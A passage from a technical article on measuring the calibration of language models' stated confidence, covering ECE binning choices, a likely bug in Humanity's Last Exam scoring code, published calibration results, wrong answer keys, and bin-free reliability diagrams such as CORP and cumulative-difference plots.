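|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

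Dai and Wang attribute the large differences on the 0–100 scale to clustering. That can't be the whole explanation, because splitting answers with the same confidence value among several bins can raise the ECE but never lower it. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 408 of the 1,000 questions, so at least four of the nine bin boundaries fell within that group. On its own, splitting the group would have made the equal-frequency score the higher of the two.

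GPT-5.2's mean confidence and accuracy differ by at most 0.051, because the ECE can't be smaller than this difference. Its equal-width ECE is higher than 0.051, so the equal-width diagram must contain both overconfident and underconfident bins, and the equal-frequency bins must have merged some of these opposite errors.

Few answers could be merged in this way. Dai and Wang name 90, 95 and 100 as typical confidence values. If these are GPT-5.2's three most common values and 90 counts towards the top bin, at least 83% of the answers fall in one equal-width bin. Only the two lowest equal-frequency bins, with 200 answers in total, could then mix answers from different equal-width bins. To account for the difference, those 200 answers would need errors in both directions averaging at least 15 points, a large but possible average. Dai and Wang don't say how they divided tied answers among the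 equal-frequency bins, so the figures are hard to check.

The table is also relevant to their advice to use a 0–20 scale. With equal-width bins, the shorter scale appears to reduce GPT-5.2's calibration error considerably, from 0.082 to 0.054. With equal-frequency bins, the error falls only from 0.051 to 0.048, and LLaMA-4-Maverick shows the same pattern. For these two models, the gain in calibration could therefore come mostly from the choice of bins. However, the main argument they give for the shorter scale is that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better on it.

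### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

Ties are common in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the source of the best-known calibration score for language models. Models are asked for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and a second model extracts both and marks the answer. The second model is instructed to enter 100 if the response contains no confidence, so some of the ties at 100 may come from missing values rather than certainty.

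The *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard organizers compute the RMS calibration error with the Hendrycks code at its default settings. The Python library pytorch-ood, which is for detecting unusual inputs, includes a version of that code that credits the original, shown in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. This version follows Nguyen and O'Connor's algorithm, with 100 answers per bin and any left over in the last one, except that it leaves the last bin out of the sum.

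The code has no rule for ordering answers with equal confidence. It uses the default sort of NumPy, a numerical library, which doesn't guarantee the order of equal values. The score can therefore depend on the order of the answers in the file.

The loop stops one bin early, probably by mistake, so the sum leaves out the answers with the highest confidence, although they still count towards the total number of answers. The listing in *AssertBench* has almost the same structure, but its loop includes the last bin. If the exam's own script matches the version in pytorch-ood, the exam's 2,500 questions make 25 bins and the score leaves out the 100 most confident answers. If one response were missing, the last bin would hold 199 answers and the score would leave out all of them.

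Leaving out the last bin hardly matters for a model that is equally overconfident everywhere, since it would turn a score of 80 into 78.4. It matters more when the overconfidence is concentrated near 100%. In the first 1,000-answer example, where the gaps were largest at the highest confidence values, it lowers the RMS error from 0.047 to 0.041.

The same loop would affect scores on small tests more. In *TCSAlgBench*, it would ignore the 78 answers in the oversized last bin, which are the most confident fifth of the test. With the default bin size, a test of 100 to 199 answers would have only one bin, which the loop would skip, so the code would return a calibration error of 0 for any model.

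### Reading the exam's scores

On the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of only 20. The table compares these two entries with some named models, using a *Humanity's Last Exam* results table from February 2026 and Scale AI's figure for o3. The last column shows roughly what each one's calibration error would be if it gave 100% confidence on every question, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

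| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry, late 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second most accurate entry, late 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 79.7 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 91.7 |
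| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is close to what it would be if the model always gave 100% confidence, which fits the pattern Dai and Wang found on easier questions. The last column also shows why a falling error is weak evidence of better calibration. If a model always gave 100%, raising its accuracy from 8% to 55% would cut its error from about 92 to 45.

A model can also lower its calibration error by being less confident on all questions. Scale AI points this out about o3, whose error of 34 was far below that of other models at the time but only slightly below a random baseline's 36. Across bins, o3's accuracy showed no clear relation to its confidence. On the easy questions of GSM8K, it was right 96.7% of the time with a mean confidence of only 84%, so its confidence seems to have been lower in general, rather than specifically on the questions it was getting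 wrong.

Noise from ties has little effect on scores this large. With bins of a hundred and an accuracy near 50%, randomly splitting ties gives even a perfectly calibrated model an error of 5 points. The squares of this noise and the error from overconfidence add, so removing the noise would only lower a score of 39 to 38.7 and a score of 20 to 19.4. The noise would matter for a much better model, because a true error of 3 would appear as 5.8.

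An unlucky sort could distort the score more. If a model gave 100% confidence on every question and got 54.8% right, its score would be about 45 with the ties in random order, but about 67 if the sort put all the wrong answers before the right ones.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer given with 100% confidence counts as a confident mistake when the key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated that finding. The organizers have since released a separate version that they continue to correct, most recently in September 2026. Any errors that remain in the original key still affect scores on its 2,500 questions, and they affect the most confident answers most.

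## What the diagrams show about language models at high confidence

In recent tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy at high confidence ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and how the researcher obtained the confidence. Nearly all the published diagrams use equal-width or hand-set bins, so we have to work out what equal-frequency bins would show from the bin counts, where researchers print them.

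### Agents that search documents

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models as agents, which use tools such as file search to complete a task. The agents answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it also held many irrelevant ones. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Sánchez sorted the answers into four hand-set bins (0–59, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100). The table shows the results for the top bin, with the clean condition first in each cell.

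| Model | Answers | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 123 / 118 | 98.5 / 98.4 | 82.9 / 81.4 | +15.6 / +17.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 122 / 103 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 85.2 / 79.6 | +14.7 / +19.4 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 104 / 101 | 97.6 / 97.4 | 85.6 / 78.2 | +12.0 / +19.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 98 / 85 | 94.8 / 93.1 | 92.9 / 91.8 | +1.9 / +1.3 |
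| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97 / 81 | 94.5 / 93.5 | 94.8 / 88.9 | −0.3 / +4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 105 / 76 | 94.4 / 94.0 | 95.2 / 93.4 | −0.8 / +0.6 |

The three models whose stated confidence averaged 97% or more were overconfident by 12 to 19 points. For the three that averaged about 94%, confidence was within 5 points of accuracy.

All 123 of GPT-5.6-sol's clean answers fall in the top bin, so its diagram is a single point. Three runs of the same question are not independent, but the overconfidence is clear even if we count each question as one result, for a total of 41. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy would then run from 0.69 to 0.91, well below 0.985. Fable 5's calibration is less certain. Its interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98 if all 97 answers are independent and is wider if they aren't, so it could still be overconfident by several points.

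The edge at 90 also makes Fable 5 look better than it would with other bins. In the clean condition, it gave 20 answers a confidence in the 80s, with a mean of 86%, but only 13 were right. If we sort its 123 answers into five bins of about 25, the lowest bin holds roughly the 26 answers below 90. Their mean confidence is 82% and their accuracy is 69%, a gap of 12 points that the top bin doesn't show. Qwen3.8-Max did worse in the 80s, with 5 right out of 13.

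Sánchez also gave five of these models an easier quiz about charts, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, so it was very well calibrated there. But it stated about the same confidence on the financial documents, where its accuracy was 14 points lower. Fable 5 was equally accurate on the quiz but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%, so it was underconfident there.

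Some of the overconfidence on the documents came from the grading. The automatic grader accepted only certain forms of an answer, so it rejected "$8.4M" when it expected "$8.4 million". A matcher that also accepted such variants changed 46 of about 1,470 marks from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. If GPT-5.6-sol failed both every time, removing them would raise its clean accuracy to 87% and cut its gap to about 11 points. With better grading, it would therefore probably still be overconfident, but the gap may be much smaller than the table shows.

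### Underconfidence on easy questions

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, compared the calibration of OpenAI's reasoning models on a very hard test and an easy one. On the hard test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, o1's stated confidence averaged 93%, but only 8% of its answers were correct. For o3, average confidence was 55% and accuracy was 20%. On the simple arithmetic problems of GSM8K, o3 was underconfident, as described earlier, while o4-mini's average confidence was 99% and its accuracy was 96.9%.

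The GSM8K diagram has ten equal-width bins and leaves out every bin with fewer than 30 answers. It also leaves out o1 and o3-mini, because they stated 100% on nearly every question. Each would have been a single point at 100% confidence and about 96% accuracy, 4 percentage points below the diagonal. The diagram therefore shows only one underconfident model and one well-calibrated one. Equal-frequency bins wouldn't have helped, because they would have split the answers tied at 100% arbitrarily. Plotting a single point for each model, labeled with its number of answers, would have been enough.

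o3's underconfidence depended partly on the prompt. Its mean confidence was 13 points below its accuracy, but its RMS calibration error was 24, so some of its answers must have had much lower confidence than the rest. When Han and colleagues asked the model to explain its confidence score as well, the values below 50 disappeared and the error fell to 9. The model still didn't give the explanations.

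The study also provides a clue about the exam's scoring code. One version of that code leaves out the bin with the most confident answers, but it was unclear whether the exam's own script does the same. Han and colleagues computed a baseline by giving each answer a random confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 100. With accuracy a, the RMS calibration error of such a baseline should be about

√(1/12 + (0.5 − a)²).

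That is 41 for o3's accuracy and 51 for o1's, but the study reports 36 and 45. Leaving out the top 7% of answers would give almost exactly the reported values. The last bin holds 100 to 199 answers, or 4 to 8% of the exam's 2,500 questions, so the script probably skipped that bin.

Underconfidence also appears in newer models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident. Nearly all its confidence values were either near 25% or between 80 and 100%. Its Brier score was 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 it would have scored by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

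### Verbalized confidence and token probability

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes earlier findings on how these stages affect calibration. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that the token probabilities of pretrained models were well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence a post-trained model states in words is better calibrated than its token probabilities.

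Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the first finding on six newer open models with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, using ten equal-width bins. The last column shows what the ECE would be if the post-trained model gave every answer a probability of 1.

| Model | ECE, pretrained (points) | ECE, post-trained (points) | Error rate, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
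| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

Post-training made calibration worse in all six pairs, although it raised accuracy. For both Gemma models, the ECE is almost equal to the error rate, so they must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 1. Token probabilities can therefore cluster near 1, just as stated confidence does. Most of the change came from the training itself, since putting the question in the chat format that users see added only 2.7 points to the ECE on average.

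This reading assumes that the figures describe the model's chosen answer. The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but its numbers don't fit that description. It reports a Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, which is right 58% of the time. At that accuracy, a score that counted all four options could not exceed about 0.32.

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence in all four options, one at a time. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 75 points. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 71, which implies that its stated confidence averaged roughly 96%. In a third experiment, they showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as the user's suggestion. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's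 own.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two kinds of confidence on the same questions. They took the token probability of the chosen letter and then asked the model, in a second step, to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. They used ten equal-width bins and 500 questions for each version of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, five small post-trained models gave these results:

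| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Verbalized confidence was worse for every model, the opposite of the 2023 finding. For every model except Llama-3.2-3B, the verbalized ECE almost equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy, which is the lower bound derived earlier. These models were overconfident at almost every confidence level, so equal-frequency bins would give almost the same score.

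The result doesn't hold for every task. On four easier tests, the difference between the two kinds of confidence was small or mixed, and for some models verbalized confidence was better calibrated. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the gap by which stated confidence exceeded accuracy fell from 60 to 32 points for Llama-3.2-3B, though the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the prompt. For the other four models, the gap changed by less than 10 points.

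The token probabilities in this comparison also depend on how researchers treat words that aren't valid answers, such as "The" or "Let", which receive some of the model's probability. Researchers can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Switching between these definitions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average and by as much as 0.825. Part of that average came from a mismatch in how the study identified the model's answer, and without the mismatch the average change was 0.114. Karmakar and Chatterjee used the divided version for their main results. It tends to place points further to the right on the diagram, because dividing by a number below 1 raises the confidence.

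Verbalized confidence has a different problem because the model may not state a usable number. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of its answers on a test of film-review sentiment. Readers could learn almost nothing about the model from a diagram of so few answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore excluded any combination of model, test and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the answers had a readable confidence.

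A model's stated confidence can rise and fall with its token probabilities without matching them. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-trained models often state higher confidence when their token probabilities are higher but remain overconfident throughout. Someone could still use such confidence to decide which answers to check first if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, Apple's on-device model stated 98.8% confidence on average, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Three comparably small models did about as badly in the same tests.

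In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two models with about 3 billion parameters. They had each model answer factual questions and then asked for its confidence. When a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one and compared its internal activity in the two cases. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise the stated confidence. Adjusting ten of these components only while the model stated its confidence cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. In the second model, though, the adjustment with the lowest ECE didn't have the best Brier score. It seems to have made the confidence values less informative while bringing their average closer to the accuracy.

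A simpler correction also works well. *BAS* (2026) reports ECEs typically between 60 and 90 points for verbalized confidence on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A correction fitted on separate marked answers reduced them to a few points. But such a correction may not work on other tasks, as GPT-5.6-sol's results suggest. A rule that lowered its 98% confidence to 83% would suit the financial documents but would make it 14 points underconfident on the chart quiz.

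### A 62-point gap in forecasts

KalshiBench, the set of 300 prediction-market questions that Nel used, also seems to show very large gaps. In Nel's table, GPT-5.2-XHigh made 104 forecasts above 90%, with a mean confidence of 95.9% and an "accuracy" of 33.7%. Nel calls this 62-point gap catastrophic. As explained earlier, though, the "accuracy" column seems to be the share of events that happened, and only 40% of the questions resolved "yes".

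Two other tables in the paper support this explanation. GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" 231 times but gave only one confidence below 50%, so it almost certainly stated its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". The paper also reports that 27.7% of the model's answers with confidence above 90% were wrong, which implies an accuracy of 72.3% and a gap of about 24 points.

The same calculation changes the picture for the other models as well:

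| Model | "No" answers | Confidence below 50% | Gap in the paper's table (points) | Error rate above 90% confidence | Implied gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 62 | 27.7% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 63 | 14.7% | 8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 57 | 31.1% | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 48 | 32.4% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 25 | 20.8% | 15 |

The implied gaps are approximate because they combine the top bin's mean confidence with an error rate that seems to cover a slightly different set of answers, including "no" forecasts with a probability below 10%. But they are probably much closer to what a user would experience than the gaps in the paper's table.

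DeepSeek-V3.2 changes the most, from the largest gap in the paper's table to the smallest implied gap. Its error rate is consistent with 5 wrong answers out of 34, and a calibrated model with the same confidence would make at least that many errors about 6% of the time. So the evidence that DeepSeek was overconfident above 90% confidence is weak. The other four models were still clearly overconfident, with error rates between 21% and 32%.

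Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the prompt, so its published diagram is easier to trust. The gap is 25 points (95% interval 9 to 47) for its 20 forecasts above 90%, and 21 points (95% interval 10 to 34) for its top 60 forecasts (0.84 forecast against 0.63 observed). The larger bin's interval excludes the largest gaps, but its lower limit is almost the same, so including 40 less confident forecasts adds little evidence that Claude was overconfident.

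### Wrong answer keys

How much overconfidence wrong answer keys can create depends on how common they are. Suppose the key is wrong for a share e of the questions, and a model's wrong answers rarely happen to match a faulty key. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of about

a × (1 − e).

If a model's true accuracy is 99% and 5% of the answer keys are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. If its stated confidence is 99%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its point lies 5 percentage points below the diagonal and it appears to make six times as many errors as its confidence implies. In the first 1,000-answer example, the top 300 answers had a measured accuracy of 92% at a mean confidence of 99.5%. If 5% of the keys were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 97%, and most of the gap would disappear.

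Error rates of this size are common in test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites estimates that ten older test sets had wrong labels for at least 3.3% of their items on average, and that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The report's own audit of an MMLU version in Arabic dialects removed 935 of 15,675 questions (6%), about half of them because the answer key was wrong.

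These error rates are enough to explain small gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not the larger ones. On GSM8K, o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence and were right about 96% of the time, and Han and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to wrong labels and grading. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 83% of the MMLU answers to which it gave 100% confidence. An answer-key error rate of 6.5% would account for well under half of that 17-point gap. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation on KalshiBench because the exchange settles each question under binding rules.

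Harder tests tend to have more errors, because fewer people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed all 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect the score. After the corrections, seven models' accuracy on the text-only questions rose by 8 to 12 points, and their calibration error fell by 7 to 10. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. The two changes are about the same size, as we would expect if the models' confidence stayed the same and only their scores changed. Most of the overconfidence remained, although the corrected exam apparently still includes the unsettled questions.

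The exam's physics questions seem to be worse. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They found that 86 of the questions were flawed, and that the grader had rejected a correct answer to 4 more. The model was wrong on the other 8. Without the flawed questions, its accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. The study didn't record confidence, but if the model's stated confidence had been 98% on every question, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have fallen from 51 points to 19.

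Even the corrected accuracy of 79% may be somewhat too high, because the physicists looked only at questions that the model had failed. If the model gave a wrong answer that matched a wrong key, the question stayed in the test and counted as a success.

Wrong answer keys matter most where the model is most accurate. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the model's true error rate is 1%, about five in six of its apparent mistakes come from the key. At a true error rate of 30%, only about one in ten do. The top bin contains few apparent mistakes, so checking them by hand takes little work. In the example above, a reviewer would check 24 answers marked wrong. The reviewer should also check a sample of the answers marked right, to avoid the one-sided check in the physics study.

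The rule used to score a model's text can distort measured accuracy even more than the answer key can. On a science test, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering. Their original rule looked for the right letter only at the start of the text or of its last line, and it gave accuracies between 10% and 20%. A rule that searched the whole text for the chosen letter gave 47% to 71% for the same outputs. Under the first rule, any reasonable confidence would have looked far too high.

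### Noise in the stated confidence

Noise in the confidence values can also cause a gap in the top bin. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question but gives a confidence of 80%, 90% or 100% at random. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its answers at 100% are right only 90% of the time, so the top bin has a gap of 10 points. The answers at 80% look underconfident by the same amount. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu described this effect in human judgment in 1994, where random error in stated probabilities can make people look overconfident even if their underlying judgments are well calibrated.

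If the underlying chances vary between questions, the effect is smaller but still present. Let μ be the average confidence, which we assume equals the average accuracy, and let r be the share of the variance in stated confidence that reflects real differences between questions. For bell-shaped distributions, the expected accuracy at stated confidence c is

μ + r × (c − μ).

This is only an approximation for probabilities, because they can't go above 1. With μ = 0.80 and r = 0.5, answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right 85% of the time, and answers with a confidence of 0.98 are right 89% of the time, so the gap grows from 5 to 9 points. A narrow top bin shows a larger gap than a wide one because it contains the answers whose confidence the noise has raised the most.

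Collecting more answers would reduce the chance error in a bin's accuracy, but not the overconfidence. Even with a million answers, the accuracy at a confidence of 0.98 would still be 89%.

Noise of this kind should produce overconfidence above the average and underconfidence below it. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on KalshiBench fit this pattern. Events it rated below 10% happened 19% of the time, events it rated above 90% happened 70% of the time, and its average forecast was only 4 points too high. But a model that consistently exaggerates would produce the same pattern. Noise alone can't explain the results for GPT-5.6-sol on the financial documents, where its average confidence over all answers was 15.6 points too high in the clean condition, or for the small models on MMLU-Pro, which were overconfident almost everywhere.

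A researcher can test for noise by asking the model twice for its confidence in the same answer. The first number determines the answer's bin, and the second its position on the horizontal axis. If the gap between confidence and accuracy comes only from random noise, the second numbers in the top bin will be lower on average, and the point will move onto the diagonal. If the model makes the same misjudgment both times, the point will stay where it is. With the two-step prompts described above, the researcher only has to repeat the second step, with some randomness in the model's output.

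Whether the gap comes from random noise or consistent exaggeration, it is still miscalibration for a user, who sees only the stated 98%. If 89% of such answers are right, someone who relies on the 98% will meet more than five times as many errors as expected. The remedy depends on the cause, because averaging several statements of confidence reduces random noise but not consistent exaggeration. Wrong answer keys affect only the measurement, since a correct answer that the test marks wrong is still correct for the user.

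## Diagrams that do not require choosing bins

### The case against choosing bins

Any binning rule leaves the researcher a choice that affects the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. They plotted the same forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams, with a sharp spike where a bin held few forecasts.

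Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) object in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. A developer who wants a model to look good can try several sets of bins and report the lowest ECE without falsifying anything. In the 1,000-answer example, the ECE with ten equal-width bins is about a third of the ECE with ten equal-frequency bins, and both are standard choices.

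The choice of bins matters more when there is less data. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used 8 to 1,024 bins to compute a version of the ECE that weights bins by their width, for an image classifier. The score stayed between 0.05 and 0.06 on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, but ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.4 on the 1,300 images of one snake species.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that if every answer has its own bin and all the confidence values differ, the calibration term of the Brier decomposition equals the whole Brier score. A diagram without chosen bins therefore still needs some way to combine answers.

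### Isotonic regression

The CORP diagram of Dimitriadis and colleagues lets the data determine the bins. It uses isotonic regression, which considers only curves that never fall as confidence rises and finds the one closest to the right and wrong marks. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve:

1. Sort the answers by confidence, and combine answers with the same confidence into one group.
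2. Compute each group's accuracy.
3. Starting from the lowest confidence, look for a group with lower accuracy than the group before it. Merge the two and compute their joint accuracy.
4. If the merged group now has lower accuracy than the group before it, merge those as well.
5. Continue until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.
6. Plot each answer's confidence against the accuracy of its final group, and join the points with straight lines.

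Each merged group appears as a horizontal segment and is in effect a bin. Tied answers stay together from the first step, so the same data always produce the same diagram, regardless of their order in the file.

In the 1,000-answer example, accuracy rises from 0.56 to 0.84 over the four groups at the low end, so they stay separate. The three sets of 300 answers with confidence above 0.9 have accuracies of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92. If we assign each hundred answers their mean confidence, the algorithm merges the first two sets into 600 answers with an accuracy of 0.965. It then adds the last set, for a total of 900 answers with an accuracy of 0.95.

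The equal-width diagram pooled the same 900 answers into one point just below the diagonal. The CORP diagram draws a horizontal line at 0.95 from a confidence of 0.92 to 0.997. The line starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so readers can still see both the underconfidence and the overconfidence. But the gap at 0.995 is 4.5 points instead of 7.5.

CORP also splits the Brier score, or any similar score, into three parts:

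score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the improvement in the score when the fitted accuracies replace the stated confidences. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy, and discrimination is how much better the fitted accuracies do than that constant. For the 1,000 answers, the split is

0.0644 = 0.0018 − 0.0068 + 0.0694.

The miscalibration of 0.0018 is much closer to the corresponding term from ten equal-frequency bins (0.0022) than to the one from ten equal-width bins (0.0002).

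The split helps in deciding what to do with a bad forecaster. In Niamey, a leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the season's average. Its miscalibration was high, at 0.066, but its discrimination was 0.044, compared with 0.030 for a statistically corrected version of the same model. So the raw forecasts contained useful information, but their probabilities were badly distorted. Part of the apparent miscalibration is probably noise, though, because the algorithm fits the curve to the same days that it scores, and there were only 92 of them.

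Dimitriadis and colleagues show the noise by extending Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars to a band around the diagonal. They resample in the same way but rerun the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on each set of imaginary marks rather than filling fixed bins. Drawing the marks from the fitted accuracies instead gives a confidence band around the curve itself. *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, the manual for Dimitriadis and Jordan's software, gives defaults of 90% bands and 100 repetitions. With so few repetitions, about five curves determine each edge of the band, so it's worth using more.

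### When accuracy falls as confidence rises

Like the monotonic-sweep rule, isotonic regression treats every fall in accuracy as confidence rises as noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this assumption natural because practitioners routinely dismiss falling curves as artifacts. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) gives a similar reason, that larger forecasts should on average mean higher true probabilities.

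That expectation is reasonable for a weather forecaster but less safe for a language model that writes a number when asked. The results for Apple's on-device model and for o3 showed that stated confidence can have almost no relation to accuracy. Accuracy could also fall as confidence rises if a model is most confident on the questions that mislead it most, such as those about common misconceptions.

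In the 1,000-answer example, the fall in accuracy is unlikely to be noise. The model got 579 of the 600 answers between 0.92 and 0.98 right, but only 276 of the 300 above 0.99. If both sets had the same true accuracy, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 tests.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated accuracy with a smaller average squared error than every binned diagram they tried, at every sample size. But in the main simulations, true accuracy equalled confidence everywhere, so CORP's assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises held by construction. CORP did slightly worse than diagrams with very few bins when true accuracy barely changed with confidence, which may be common for language models.

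The top end of the curve has a second problem when all the confidence values differ. If the most confident answer is right, the curve ends at 100%, because there is no answer above it to lower its fitted accuracy. With a true accuracy of 92%, this happens 92% of the time, and on average the 11 or 12 most confident answers form a segment at 100%. Both problems raise the curve at the highest confidence values, which makes overconfidence there look smaller than it is.

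A long horizontal segment at the top of a CORP diagram means that accuracy did not rise with confidence in that range, but it doesn't show whether accuracy was flat or falling. Printing the raw accuracy of answers with confidence above 0.99 beside the diagram would show which.

### Cumulative differences

Another approach avoids estimating accuracy at each confidence value and instead adds up the errors in confidence. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, builds the plot as follows:

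1. Sort the N answers by confidence, with ties in random order.
2. For each answer, subtract the confidence from the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong).
3. Add up these differences from the lowest confidence to the k-th answer, and divide by N. Call the result Cₖ.
4. Plot Cₖ against k/N.

The slope of any stretch of the curve is the accuracy of the answers in that stretch minus their mean confidence. A calibrated stretch is therefore roughly level, and an overconfident one slopes downwards. The height of the curve at a given point doesn't matter for judging calibration there, because it reflects the accumulated differences from answers with lower confidence.

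For the 1,000-answer example, the curve goes through these points:

| Answers so far | Confidence of the answers just added | Height of the curve | Slope of the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.92 to 0.94 | +0.0120 | +0.04 |
| 700 | 0.96 to 0.98 | +0.0090 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 to 0.997 | −0.0135 | −0.075 |

The final slope shows the full 7.5-point gap, without pooling in less confident answers. The final height, −0.0135, is the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence, and its absolute value is the lower bound derived earlier for the ECE.

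This plot is particularly good at showing the crowded top end. Its horizontal axis counts answers, so the 300 answers above 0.99 take up 3 of its 10 centimetres. On an axis of confidence, they would take up less than a millimetre. In the ImageNet test by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, a third of the images had confidence of at least 0.97, and the model was well calibrated on them. They say that only the cumulative plot made this easy to see.

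Randomly ordering predictions with tied confidence prevents the sort from creating false patterns among them, but it still adds random wiggles to the curve. The curve's total rise or fall across a tied group is the same in any order, so drawing a straight line across the group removes the wiggles and loses no information about calibration.

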